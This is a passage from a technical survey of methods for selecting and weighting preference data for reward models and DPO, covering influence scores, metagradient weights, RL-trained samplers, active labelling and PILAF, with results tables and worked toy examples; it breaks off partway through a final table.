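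Scoring the 5,000 pairs with LossDiff-IRM took two minutes for the smaller model and five for the larger one. Scoring 48,908 pairs with 8-billion-parameter models took more than two hours. These times seem to exclude the method's two other runs, a warm-up on the training set and a run of the auxiliary model on 12,227 validation pairs. If each of those runs lasts one epoch and the final model trains for two epochs on 64% of the data, the total is about 124,000 pair updates. Ordinary training for two epochs on all the data takes 98,000. So the method doesn't save computing time, and a developer would use it only to get a better model.

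### Results on larger models

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on five language models, using both DPO and SLiC, a similar method with a different loss. A judge model compared each trained model's responses with those of the same model before preference training. With DPO, the win rates on AlpacaEval were:

| Model | All pairs | Random subset | Chosen by reward model | LossDiff-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
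| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.4 | 75.9 | 83.8 | 87.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 63.9 | 64.1 | 69.4 | 71.5 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 67.1 | 64.0 | 70.9 | 76.0 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 66.2 | 68.2 | 70.8 | 76.4 |
| Pythia 410M | 73.5 | 76.6 | 80.6 | 85.2 |

For each model, the three selected subsets are the same size, between 52% and 64% of the data. LossDiff-IRM beat a random subset by 7 to 12 percentage points, so the benefit doesn't come just from using less data. It also beat a much simpler filter, in which Zhang and colleagues used an external reward model to select pairs by their reward gap, but by only 2 to 6 points.

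Zhang and colleagues report an average gain in win rate of 13.58% over training on all the data, across all the models, benchmarks and both training methods. This gain is relative and amounts to about nine percentage points on average, as when a win rate rises from 66% to 75%. They describe the win rates as length-controlled, but they appear only to have told the judge to ignore length, which is a weaker control than a statistical correction.

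On Qwen3 8B, the method did less well against stronger competitors, losing on three of the four benchmarks to either a filter that combines explicit and implicit reward gaps or a method that generates new pairs. On Llama 3.1 8B, it beat both on every benchmark.

LossDiff-IRM also uses a validation set that ordinary training doesn't. To check whether this explained the gain, Zhang and colleagues added the validation pairs to the training data and found no consistent improvement. With Llama, the AlpacaEval win rate fell from 78.4% to 73.2%. The validation labels don't have to be very accurate. After the team flipped 40% of them, Llama's win rate with LossDiff-IRM was 80.4%, lower than with the original labels but still higher than when training on all the data.

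These experiments don't show whether dropping the most influential pairs helps. When the team varied the thresholds, they always cut the same share from both ends, so all of the gain could come from removing the least influential pairs. Models trained on only the dropped pairs did poorly, but those pairs also came from both ends. Removing only the least influential pairs would be a simple and useful comparison.

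Zhang and colleagues also argue that a pair's value depends on the model, because their method selected different pairs for different models. The selections overlapped more within the Pythia family than between families. Gao and colleagues found that difficulty rankings transfer between model sizes, which is compatible with this result because they tested models from a single family. A developer may be able to reuse a selection within a family but probably not across families.

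### Reducible holdout loss

LossDiff closely resembles an earlier method for classifiers, reducible holdout loss. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, wanted to find the training example that would most improve predictions on held-out data, without having to train on every candidate. By Bayes' rule,

log P(held-out labels | data, example) = log P(example's label | data, held-out set) − log P(example's label | data) + log P(held-out labels | data)

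The last term is the same for every candidate, so only the other two matter. Since a loss is a negative log-probability, the best example is the one with the largest value of

loss under the current model − loss under a model that has also seen the held-out set

In other words, an example helps to predict the held-out set exactly as much as the held-out set helps to predict the example. To save computation, Mindermann and colleagues replace the second model with a small one trained only on the held-out set. These invented numbers show how the score treats three kinds of example:

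| Example | Loss, current model | Loss, held-out model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already learned | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Mislabelled | 2.5 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| Learnable but not yet learned | 2.5 | 0.4 | 2.1 |

Selecting by the current model's loss alone would give the last two examples equal value. The held-out model can distinguish them because a wrong label can't be predicted from the held-out set.

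At each training step, Mindermann and colleagues scored a large random batch and trained on the highest-scoring tenth. They compared this with random selection and with selecting the examples with the highest loss. Final accuracy on three image datasets was:

| Dataset | Highest loss | Random | Reducible holdout loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 87% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10, 10% of labels randomised | 28% | 85% | 91% |
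| CIFAR-100 | 42% | 54% | 61% |
| CIFAR-100, 10% of labels randomised | 4% | 50% | 60% |
| Clothing-1M (labels from the web) | 65% | 70% | 72% |

On CIFAR-10, selecting the hardest examples worked well with clean labels but very badly with noisy ones. Preference labels are probably even noisier, although training only on the tenth of examples with the highest loss is more extreme than most methods for selecting preference pairs.

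On Clothing-1M, reducible holdout loss took two epochs to match the best accuracy that random selection reached in 50. Comparing epochs overstates the saving, because selection also takes computation. According to *No Train No Gain* (2023), which re-tested the method on language models, this computation includes training the held-out model, running it over the whole training set, and scoring each large batch. Mindermann and colleagues report that on Clothing-1M the method took 2.7 times less computation, including the computation for the held-out model.

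The two methods calculate nearly the same score, but Mindermann and colleagues train on the highest-scoring examples, while Zhang and colleagues discard them. Both may work partly because Mindermann and colleagues recompute the current model's loss at every step, so an example drops out once the model has learned it. Zhang and colleagues score each pair once and then train on the selected set for two epochs. This difference supports the idea that their top third failed because its scores went out of date. But image labels are also less subjective than preferences, so the comparison doesn't rule out Zhang and colleagues' own explanation.

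*Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* (2026) applies a similar adaptive approach to DPO. It scores pairs by their gradients during training and keeps those whose scores aren't negative, so the developer doesn't have to decide in advance what share to remove.

### Finding mislabelled pairs in reward-model data

With explicit reward models, influence functions have succeeded most clearly at finding bad labels. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data, after changing 6.56% of the labels to favour the longer response. For validation, they used pairs in which the chosen response was both helpful and short.

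They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen altered pair a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen unaltered one. Influence scored 0.8, compared with about 0.6 for the alternatives. These included two measures of difficulty, the reward model's confidence in the label and the entropy of its prediction, so the result directly supports the claim that difficulty is a poor substitute for effect on held-out data.

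The team then applied the method to the original labels and had the 100 pairs with the most harmful influence checked by people, who judged 47 to be mislabelled, 38 correct and 15 ties. In a random sample of 100 pairs, 13 were mislabelled. Influence therefore makes wrong labels much easier to find, but deleting all the flagged pairs would remove nearly as many correct labels as wrong ones.

Detection also depends on the validation set. As few as 50 validation pairs were enough, but when Min and colleagues took them from a different dataset, HelpSteer2, the AUC fell to 0.62. To make the method practical, they approximated the Hessian and compressed each gradient from 42 million numbers to about 65,000. Compressing the gradients for 100,000 pairs still took 11 hours, and computing the influence scores then took about a minute and a half.

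Finding bad labels is useful only if removing them produces a better reward model. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (Fein and Aranguiz-Dias, 2025) tested whether it does, using a 1-billion-parameter reward model and about 8,500 pairs of short summaries. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias estimated each pair's average influence on 100 validation pairs, removed the most harmful pairs, and retrained the model from the start.

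Removing the worst 10% raised accuracy by 1.5%, which was not statistically significant. With 1,000 test pairs, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the experiment couldn't have reliably detected such a small gain. Removing 15% gave about the same accuracy as the full dataset. To save computing time, the team left out the posts that the summaries described. The reward model therefore couldn't check whether a summary was accurate, and the result may not apply to ordinary preference data.

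Fein and Aranguiz-Dias also compared the influence function with the plain dot product. The dot product was better at finding helpful pairs, but no better than random selection at finding harmful ones. Removing the 30% of pairs that the dot product rated most helpful reduced the reward model's accuracy to chance, while removing the influence function's top 30% left accuracy at about 56%. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias suggest that curvature matters more for harmful pairs, but the two methods rated mostly the same pairs as worst, so it's unclear why only one of them found pairs worth removing.

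These results are hard to reconcile with the truncated influence function, which relies on the dot product and discards the highest-scoring pairs. If removing such pairs can ruin a reward model, they must contain something necessary for training it well. Zhang and colleagues worked with DPO and removed far fewer of them, which may explain the difference, but nobody seems to have run the two tests on the same data.

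Outside preference training, influence has a mixed record for choosing data. *Influcoder* (2026) cites evidence that it consistently beats other methods at finding toxic examples, but also that a method based on a model's internal activations can select better training data at larger scales. Influence scores can also favour responses of a particular length, because length affects gradient size. Other methods learn a weight for each pair instead of ranking pairs by a one-step estimate. Some do this with metagradients, which measure how the weights affect held-out performance through training. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) compares learned weights for reward-model data with TRAK, a relative of the influence function that requires less compute.

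## Learning weights and samplers from validation gain

With influence scores, the developer still has to decide which pairs to keep. Another approach is to learn a weight for each pair. The developer trains a model on the weighted pairs, measures its loss on held-out target data, and adjusts each pair's weight in the direction that would have lowered this loss.

### Two nested loops

Researchers call this a bilevel problem because one optimisation sits inside another. Let ℓ_i(θ) be the loss on pair i for a model with parameters θ, and let w_i be the pair's weight. The inner loop trains the model to minimise

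w₁ℓ₁(θ) + w₂ℓ₂(θ) + … + w_nℓ_n(θ)

and ends at parameters θ(w), which depend on the weights. The outer loop looks for weights of zero or more that minimise the target loss, L(θ(w)). The target data affect the model only through the weights.

Take the toy reward model from the previous section, with its validation pair as the target. If the helpful and harmful training pairs have weights a and b, an inner step of size 0.1 moves the accuracy parameter from 0 to 0.05a and the length parameter from 0 to 0.1b. The target pair's chosen response is 2 units more accurate and 1 unit shorter than the rejected one, so its reward gap is

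2 × 0.05a − 1 × 0.1b = 0.1(a − b)

With both weights at 1, the updates from the two pairs cancel out and the target loss stays at 0.693. The derivative of the target loss is −0.05 with respect to the helpful pair's weight and +0.05 with respect to the harmful pair's. An outer step of size 10 therefore changes the weights to 1.5 and 0.5. The developer resets the parameters to zero and repeats the inner step with the new weights.

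| Outer steps taken | Weight of helpful pair | Weight of harmful pair | Target loss after the inner step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.644 |
| 2 | 1.975 | 0.025 | 0.600 |

When the inner loop is a single step, these derivatives are the dot products from the previous section multiplied by the negative of the step size, but here the developer measures them again after every change. The second outer step moves the weights by 0.475 instead of 0.5 because the model already ranks the target pair slightly better.

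### From one step to a segment of training

In 2018, Ren and colleagues applied the one-step version to image classifiers. As Zhang and Pfister (2021) describe it in *Learning Fast Sample Re-weighting Without Reward Data*, the method takes a trial step on each batch and computes how the loss on a clean validation set would change with each example's weight. It sets the weights from these derivatives, scales them to add up to 1, and then makes the real update. Training takes about three times as long as usual and needs more memory.

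Zhang and Pfister reduce the computation by differentiating through only part of the network, such as its last layer. Instead of a separate validation set, they use the training examples whose loss falls most during the trial step. This relies on wrong labels being harder to learn than correct ones, at least early in training. That is plausible for random errors, but if labellers consistently favour long answers, pairs whose labels reflect that bias are easy to learn and could end up in the substitute validation set.

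One-step methods also credit a pair only for its immediate effect. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues instead use metagradients, the derivatives of the target loss with respect to the pairs' weights. They compute these exactly with an existing algorithm, REPLAY, by applying the chain rule back through the model's updates over many training steps.

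Going back through a whole training run for every change to the weights would be very slow, so Driss and colleagues divide the run into segments, usually ten. With 155,577 pairs in batches of 128, a run has about 1,200 steps and a segment about 120. After each segment, they compute the metagradient, update the weights, and continue training. After the last segment, they return to the initial model and start again with the current weights. One run gives ten weight updates instead of one, but each metagradient is based on the target loss at the end of its segment, so it misses effects that appear only later.

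The weights change fairly slowly. In the comparisons with other selection methods, an update moves a weight up or down by 0.1. Each pair normally appears once per run, so a weight that starts at 1 should still be between 0 and 2 after ten runs.

Driss and colleagues report that their method performs much worse when each segment is a single step, and suggest that this may explain some earlier failures of reweighting. However, this comparison does not directly test Ren and colleagues' method, which starts the weights afresh for every batch, because the single-step version is still Driss and colleagues' own method with very short segments.

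### Adapting general votes to STEM questions

The main experiments train explicit reward models on votes from users of Arena, a company that ranks language models by asking people to compare the models' answers. All seven authors are affiliated with Arena or another company, Hiddenweights. Arena also supplied one of the two target sets and the votes behind the model rankings used in a later test, so independent replication would be especially useful.

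The harder target was STEM, a set of mathematics, science and coding pairs whose labels came from qualified annotators or from checking the answers. The team used 6,796 of these pairs to learn the weights and another 6,796 for testing. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter reward model on all 155,577 votes. They compared learned weights with three methods that score each pair once and keep the highest-scoring pairs: TRAK, influence functions, and TracIn, which sums gradient dot products over training.

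| Method | Test loss, keeping 10% of pairs | Test loss, keeping 90% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 1.023 | 0.619 |
| Influence functions | 1.764 | 0.627 |
| TracIn | 1.739 | 0.643 |

Learned weights, which keep every pair, gave a loss of 0.578, compared with 0.619 for TRAK, the best selection method here. Learned weights also had the lowest loss on three other training sets, but beat the best selection method by less, 0.025 to 0.033.

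In a separate run, weighting reduced the reward model's STEM test loss from 0.663 to 0.557. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693, so the unweighted model was barely better than chance. A loss of 0.557 corresponds to giving the correct label a probability of about 57% on a typical pair, so the weighted model is substantially better but still weak at judging STEM answers.

Keeping only a tenth of the pairs made all three selection methods worse than a coin toss. Driss and colleagues suspect response length. People preferred the shorter response in 40% of pairs in the full set of votes, but in 81% of the tenth that TracIn chose. A reward model trained on those pairs could learn to prefer short answers. Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because the share was only 57% for influence functions, which had an even higher loss. The team also repeated the selected pairs until they filled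 a normal-length run, which may have contributed, although early stopping should have limited the damage.

Learning the weights takes a lot of compute. On a set of 77,000 votes, the method needed four runs and 58 GPU-hours to reach a loss that no other method had matched with the same compute or less. With less compute available, a selection method was the better choice. The estimate for the selection methods leaves out the search for the best share of pairs to keep, so the true difference in compute is smaller than it appears.

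### Dividing scarce target data

A developer with several thousand good STEM pairs could also train on them directly. Driss and colleagues tested this by adding STEM pairs to 33,000 Arena votes. They tried four budgets, from a quarter of the 6,796 pairs to all of them, and used the pairs in three ways: all for training, all for learning the weights, or 250 for the weights and the rest for training. Splitting the pairs gave the lowest test loss at every budget.

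This is probably the most useful result for a developer, since 250 pairs is a small collection. But even with the full budget, STEM pairs made up only about 17% of the training data. The weights may have helped partly by making those pairs count for more, which the developer could do more simply by repeating them. The experiment doesn't include repetition as a comparison.

Driss and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why weighting might beat fine-tuning on the target data. In their linear regression problem, about half the training labels have a small systematic error, and there are fewer target examples than parameters. They compare two methods:

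- Fine-tuning first fits the training data and then the target data. Some of the bias remains however much training data there is, because the target set is too small to correct it.
- An idealised form of weighting tries every subset of a given size and keeps the one whose fitted model has the lowest target loss. Its error shrinks to zero as the training set grows.

So a target set that is too small to train a model can still be enough to choose between models. But no practical algorithm can try every subset, and the theorem doesn't apply to the metagradient method.

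### Calculating weights from embeddings

If every pair has its own weight, the weights are useless for pairs that arrive later. Driss and colleagues therefore also learn a formula that calculates the weight. A frozen OpenAI model converts the prompt and each response into a list of 1,536 numbers, called an embedding. Joined together, these give a vector φ with 4,608 entries, and the pair's weight is

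w = log(1 + e^(a·φ + b))

where the outer loop learns the vector a and the number b. The logarithm keeps the weight positive. The formula has 4,609 parameters however many pairs there are.

With about 45,000 training pairs, the formula produced STEM losses similar to those from individual weights. A formula this simple can give more weight to certain subjects or writing styles, but it probably can't detect whether a particular calculation is right. The similar losses therefore suggest that much of the benefit on STEM comes from emphasising relevant kinds of pairs rather than finding individual labelling errors.

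The team then used the weights learned with the 0.5-billion-parameter model, unchanged, to train reward models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. At every size, both the individual weights and the formula gave a lower loss than equal weights. The formula also helped when the team applied it to about 3.5 times as many votes, most of which had not been used to fit it. A developer could therefore save compute by learning the weights on a small model and using them to train a large one.

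All these models belong to the Qwen 2.5 family, so it isn't clear whether the weights would work for other families. Gao and colleagues found that larger models can use harder pairs, so weights learned with a small model might be too low for those pairs. Comparing those weights with ones learned with a 7-billion-parameter model would show how much performance is lost by using the small model.

### Bots and synthetic labels

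The second target set, Expert, contains Arena votes on sophisticated, specialised prompts. Driss and colleagues mixed 10,000 pairs that Arena had flagged as bot activity or deliberate manipulation with between 10,000 and 100,000 ordinary votes. The flagged pairs could harm an unweighted reward model, especially when they made up a large share of the data. Weighting recovered the lost performance in almost every mixture, and the weights of the flagged pairs fell during training even though the method had no access to the flags.

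The team also asked Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, to choose the better response in each pair. It agreed with the human vote 68% of the time. They then compared 45,000 human labels, 110,000 Gemini labels, and both together:

- Without weighting, the human labels alone gave the lowest test loss, and adding the Gemini labels made it worse.
- With weighting, the combination did best, and the Gemini labels alone came much closer to the human ones.

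This doesn't necessarily mean the method found Gemini's mistakes. Human labellers often disagree with each other, so some of the disagreement with Gemini may be ordinary differences of opinion. Also, because the target labels are Arena votes, the method gives more weight to labels that help predict Arena users' preferences, including any biases.

The choice of validation set matters for any method of this kind. *GradAlign* (2026) uses a small validation set to choose problems for training language models with reinforcement learning. It warns that validating on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, would select the wrong problems for a model that will be tested on AIME, a mathematics competition.

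A well-matched target can still be too small for the number of weights. In some Expert runs, including one on all 155,577 votes, the first few updates lowered the test loss and later ones raised it. Expert has only 3,000 target pairs, so the individual weights could easily overfit to them.

### Ranking models as the outer target

The inner and outer loops don't have to use the same objective. Driss and colleagues wanted a reward model whose average scores would put language models in the same order as Arena's users do. The usual measure of agreement between two rankings, Spearman correlation, has no useful derivative because ranks jump when two scores cross. They therefore replaced the rank of a model with average score u_i by a smooth version:

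soft rank = 1 + Σ σ((u_j − u_i)/τ), summed over all the other models j

A rival with a much higher score adds nearly 1 to the rank, and one with a much lower score adds almost nothing. The constant τ sets how gradual the change is. The outer loop maximises the correlation between the soft ranks from the reward model and those from the human votes.

| Loss used to train the reward model | Target used to learn the weights | Spearman correlation | Average error in rank |
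|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | None (equal weights) | 0.541 | 7.91 |
| Bradley-Terry | Bradley-Terry | 0.565 | 7.67 |
| Bradley-Terry | Ranking | 0.625 | 7.31 |
| Ranking | None (equal weights) | 0.325 | 9.05 |

Ranking worked best as the outer target and worst as the training loss, probably because the ranking depends only on each model's average score. Training on it therefore gives the reward model little information about which of two particular responses is better. The Bradley-Terry loss provides that information for every pair, and the outer loop only has to set each pair's weight.

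The result held up when the team repeated the comparison on nine splits, each holding out a different set of language models. The median correlation was 0.83 with equal weights, 0.88 with the Bradley-Terry target and 0.95 with the ranking target. A weighting formula learned on 50,000 pairs and applied to 92,000 raised the correlation from 0.648 to 0.915, close to the 0.925 from individual weights.

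A reward model can rank language models well without scoring individual answers well. For example, if the strongest models tend to share a style, rewarding that style improves the ranking. These tests measured only the ranking, so they don't show whether the reward model also became better for training a policy.

### Weighting whole datasets

Overfitting to the target is much less of a risk when there are only a few weights to learn. *A Tale of Two Problems* (Zhang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) learns one weight for each of three datasets. All three contain the same prompts and responses, but one is scored for coherence, one for verbosity, and one with random numbers. The targets are validation losses on five criteria, including helpfulness and correctness.

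The criteria can conflict, so the developer assigns an importance to each one. The method multiplies each of the five losses by its importance and minimises the largest result. It also avoids running a full inner loop for every change to the dataset weights. The gradient of the training loss is zero when inner training has finished, so the method adds a penalty for any gradient that remains and updates the model and the dataset weights together.

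The method converged in about 70 seconds, while three earlier methods took between roughly 500 and 20,000 seconds. It also found a wider range of trade-offs between the criteria. The most direct test would be whether it gave the random scores a low weight, but this is uncertain because the reported results are losses and running times, not the learned weights. The theory also assumes a convex training loss, in which every local minimum is a global minimum, and this is not true of neural networks in general.

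This experiment is also quite different from ordinary reward modelling because its reward model was a small network trained to predict numerical ratings by squared error, not to rank preference pairs. A single weight per dataset can't remove a bad pair from an otherwise good dataset, whereas Driss and colleagues' individual weights can.

### Samplers trained by reinforcement learning

Computing metagradients requires differentiating through training. Reinforcement learning avoids this by treating data selection as a series of decisions. A sampler chooses a batch, the model trains on it, and the sampler's reward is the validation gain, which is the model's improvement on held-out target data. The two examples below come from fine-tuning language models, not from training reward models.

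Lv, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RAISE*, train a small network to choose instructions and answers for a language model to learn from. At each training step, the method works as follows:

1. The state is a list of 39 numbers for each example. Two give the model's current validation performance and how much of training is complete. The others describe the example's difficulty and meaning, and how often the sampler has already chosen it.
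2. The action is a batch. The sampler scores every example, and the method takes the highest-scoring ones from each of several clusters of similar examples.
3. The reward is the fall in validation loss after the model trains on the batch. If the loss goes from 0.69 to 0.66, then to 0.67 and 0.60, the rewards are 0.03, −0.01 and 0.07. They add up to 0.09, the total improvement.
4. The update uses PPO. A second network predicts the total of the rewards still to come, and PPO raises the scores of examples from batches that did better than predicted.

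Because the sampler learns from the total, it can choose a batch that raises the loss at first if that leads to a larger improvement later. But every example in a batch gets the same reward, so the sampler needs many batches to learn which examples helped. A metagradient gives a separate derivative for each example.

Lv and colleagues trained the sampler over 20 rounds of fine-tuning and tested it on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions. These are the average accuracies on three question-answering benchmarks:

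| Model | Before training | All data | Random 1% | Easy to hard | RAISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.3 | 39.4 | 39.4 | 40.1 | 40.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52.7 | 54.3 | 54.2 | 51.1 | 55.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 62.2 | 63.7 | 63.9 | 64.4 | 64.8 |

RAISE beat random selection by 0.8 to 1.3 points. It only slightly beat a simple easy-to-hard order on two of the three models, but that order left the third model worse than before training. RAISE also used nearly 300 validation questions from each benchmark, which the other methods didn't use, so this extra information may explain some of its advantage.

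Lv and colleagues report that RAISE needs only 1% of the update steps of full training. That figure excludes the 20 rounds that train the sampler, which bring the total to about 21%, and the validation check after every step. Memory is another limit, because the method stores the state of every example at each step. They say this becomes prohibitive at around 200,000 examples. Many preference datasets are smaller, but SHP is nearly twice that size.

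Jha, Gupta and Nandi (2025), in *RL-Guided Data Selection for Language Model Finetuning*, choose whole clusters of data before the final model is trained. The state is the set of clusters chosen so far, the action adds another, and the reward is the resulting change in a smaller model's validation loss, on a logarithmic scale. They tried several learning algorithms, including PPO and deep Q-networks (DQN), which learn to predict the long-term value of each choice. Each method selected 5% of the data, and the team measured the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on it:

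| Selection method | ANLI | GooglePlay | MetaHate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 64.8 | 68.1 | 83.2 | 49.4 |
| Random 5% | 54.2 | 58.3 | 72.6 | 40.9 |
| DQN | 57.6 | 65.6 | 69.4 | 44.3 |
| PPO | 54.2 | 62.3 | 60.9 | 44.8 |
| PPO with a pretrained value network | 56.2 | 60.2 | 88.0 | 44.2 |
| Bayesian search | 53.8 | 68.4 | 94.0 | 41.7 |

Jha and colleagues write that all their reinforcement learning policies beat random selection, but DQN and ordinary PPO did worse than random selection on MetaHate, a hate-speech dataset. Their largest gain, 10.8 points over training on the full dataset, came from Bayesian search, which learns to predict the reward of a set of clusters and then tests the most promising sets. It uses validation gain without training a reinforcement learning policy. The best method varied between datasets, and a developer who has to try several loses much of the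 saving from training on 5% of the data.

Neither paper tests a reward model. The closest preference method is SamS, Huang and colleagues' scheduler for DPO, but its reward comes from the loss on training batches rather than a separate target set. Training a sampler on validation gain would be harder with preference pairs, because reward models usually train for only one pass and a single batch may change the validation loss by less than the noise from the validation labels.

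## Choosing which responses to compare before they are labelled

Selecting from labelled pairs saves computing time, but the developer has already paid for the labels. Choosing the pairs first and labelling only those would be cheaper. Without labels, though, the developer can't tell whether the reward model ranks a pair correctly, or compute a signed reward gap or a held-out loss. The developer has to estimate how much the model would learn from a comparison, whichever response the labeller prefers.

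In active preference learning, the developer trains a reward model on a few labelled pairs, uses it to choose a batch of unlabelled pairs, pays people to label them, retrains, and repeats. *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early version for DPO. Its rule for choosing pairs combines the entropy of the language model's predictions with how strongly the model's implicit reward favours one response over the other. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) reported that its method, BAL-PM, needed 33% to 68% fewer labels on two human preference datasets.

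### Near-ties that cover different features

One simple rule is to label the pairs whose predicted preference is closest to 50%. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, argue that a good batch also has to cover the space of possible responses, since near-ties may all test the same thing. They measure both with Fisher information, which tells statisticians how precisely a dataset determines a model's parameters. For a reward model that is linear in some features, let x be the difference between the two responses' features and p the predicted probability that the first response wins. The information in a batch is the matrix

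I = Σ p(1 − p) x xᵀ

The factor p(1 − p) is the curvature from the MARS argument. It is largest for near-ties and doesn't depend on the label. The factor x xᵀ is small when the model represents the two responses almost identically, the case where Xie and colleagues found weak updates. Shen and colleagues look for the batch with the largest determinant of I, a criterion statisticians call D-optimality. The determinant is zero if the batch gives no information about some direction in feature space.

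Suppose a reward model uses only accuracy and length, and the budget allows two labels. In two of the available pairs, the responses differ only by one unit of accuracy, and the predicted reward gap is 0. In a third, they differ only by one unit of length, and the gap is 2. Choosing the near-ties selects both accuracy pairs, which gives a determinant of 0 because neither provides information about length. D-optimality selects one accuracy pair and the length pair, which give a determinant of 0.25 × 0.105, or about 0.026.

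Checking every possible batch would take too long, so Shen and colleagues score each pair by how quickly the determinant for the whole pool would grow as that pair's weight increased. In the example, the length pair scores twice as high as either accuracy pair. Because the method scores pairs separately, it could choose several near-copies of one useful pair. For a neural reward model, the features come from the last layer before the score.

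One experiment compared eight selection rules on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, training small explicit reward models on embeddings from three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. An existing reward model supplied the labels. The tests measured how well each trained model ranked 500 responses to a prompt and how good its top choice was. D-optimality and a variant that also counts the information in earlier labels did best, and their results varied less between runs. They outperformed a rule that chose only near-ties and one that covered the feature space without considering the predictions, which supports combining the two aims.

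All the rules generally worked better when the pairs could contain responses to different prompts, and the near-tie rule improved most. A reward model can label such pairs easily because it scores each response separately. A person would probably be less reliable at judging whether a good recipe is better than a mediocre poem.

### Labelling until the order is clear

D-optimality reduces uncertainty about the model's parameters, including uncertainty that has no effect on which response the model prefers. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, propose choosing the pair with the highest value of

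half-width of the confidence interval for the gap − |estimated gap|

Suppose one pair has an estimated gap of 3 ± 2. The whole interval is above zero, so the order is already clear and the pair scores −1. Another pair, at 0.2 ± 0.8, scores 0.6. A rule based only on the width of the interval would select the first pair for labelling, while Zhao and Jun's rule would select the second.

They show that the difference can be large. In their example, each of d pairs depends on a separate parameter. One pair has a small true gap ε, and the rest have a gap of 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the width-based rule needs d/ε² labels to order every pair correctly, while theirs needs d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels compared with 200. This assumes that the developer can get fresh, independent labels on the same pair as often as needed.

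Zhao and Jun's goal of ordering every pair correctly may not suit a developer who wants to train a policy. When two responses are nearly tied, choosing the worse one loses little reward, even if avoiding the mistake would take many labels. They leave open how the reward model's performance affects the final policy.

Zhao and Jun's best-of-8 test comes closer to measuring this. They trained a linear reward model on frozen embeddings from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, with real labels from Anthropic's data. For each of 1,000 new prompts, the reward model picked one of eight responses, and two larger reward models judged its choice. Zhao and Jun report their method's improvement as a share of the competing method's gain over a random choice. If the competing method gains 1.00 points and theirs gains 1.05, the improvement is 5%.

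Their rule beat all five competitors on average, with both judges and at all three labelling budgets. But its advantage over D-optimality was small, and some of the confidence intervals included zero. It is also unclear which version of D-optimality they tested. Their formula for it weights pairs using the current reward model, as Shen and colleagues do, but they attribute its weaker results late in training to its ignoring the labels.

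A synthetic experiment with a more elaborate version of the method shows more clearly why near-ties alone are a poor choice. The pool contained 40 near-ties that mostly tested a single direction in feature space and 60 pairs with wide gaps that tested many others. The rule of choosing the pairs with the smallest estimated gaps used most of the labels on the near-ties. It left many of the wide-gap pairs uncertain and did much worse than all the other rules.

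### Sampling responses to suit the policy

These rules choose among existing responses, but a developer can also change how the policy generates them. *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) does this because the Bradley-Terry loss and the policy's objective (expected true reward minus the KL penalty) weight the same error differently.

Let Δ* be the true reward gap of a pair and Δ the gap under the model. The pair's average contribution to the loss gradient is proportional to σ(Δ*) − σ(Δ), while its contribution to the gradient of the policy's objective is proportional to Δ* − Δ. If the true gap is 0.5 and the model's is −0.5, the error Δ* − Δ is 1 and the difference between the sigmoids is 0.24. If the gaps are 4 and 3, the error is also 1 but the difference between the sigmoids is 0.03. Training on this loss therefore does little to correct errors on pairs with large gaps, even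 though errors of the same size matter equally to the policy's objective.

PILAF compensates by sampling wide-gap pairs more often. It uses two variants of the current policy π, where r is the implicit reward:

π⁺(y|x) ∝ π(y|x) · e^(r(x,y))  and  π⁻(y|x) ∝ π(y|x) · e^(−r(x,y))

Some pairs consist of two responses from π, and the rest have one response from π⁺ and one from π⁻. In the theoretical version, which also weights the prompts, this multiplies the weight of each pair by a factor proportional to

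2 + e^Δ + e^(−Δ) = 1 / [σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ))]

The denominator is the slope of the sigmoid at Δ. For small errors, σ(Δ*) − σ(Δ) is approximately that slope times (Δ* − Δ), so the slope cancels and the loss gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of the policy's objective.

Compared with ordinary sampling, a pair with a gap of 3 therefore gets about 5.5 times the weight of a pair with a gap of 0. This is compatible with the case for near-ties, because a near-tie can give more information about the parameters while the policy's objective still depends on getting wide gaps right. Feng and colleagues themselves write that feedback is most informative when the responses are similar in quality but have very different gradients.

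The practical version leaves out the prompt weights, uses each kind of pair half the time, and applies the formulas one token at a time. The variants, π⁺ and π⁻, stay close to the policy. For example, with β = 0.1, if the policy gives one of two possible tokens a probability of 60% and the reference model gives it 20%, π⁺ gives it 64% and π⁻ gives it 56%. On average, generating a pair takes 1.5 times the usual compute.

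Feng and colleagues tested PILAF with DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, using a reward model as the labeller. In the iterative setting they collected a large batch of labels before training on it, and in the online setting they collected new labels at every step. The objective in this table is the average reward minus 0.1 times the KL divergence, and higher is better.

| Sampling method | Iterative, reward | Iterative, KL | Iterative, objective | Online, reward | Online, KL | Online, objective |
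|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two responses from the policy | −10.16 | 35.20 | −13.68 | −4.96 | 21.50 | −7.11 |
| Best and worst of 8, by implicit reward | −10.13 | 32.38 | −13.37 | −5.54 | 12.35 | −6.77 |
| One from the policy, one from the reference | −10.51 | 22.86 | −12.80 | −6.42 | 16.46 | −8.96 |
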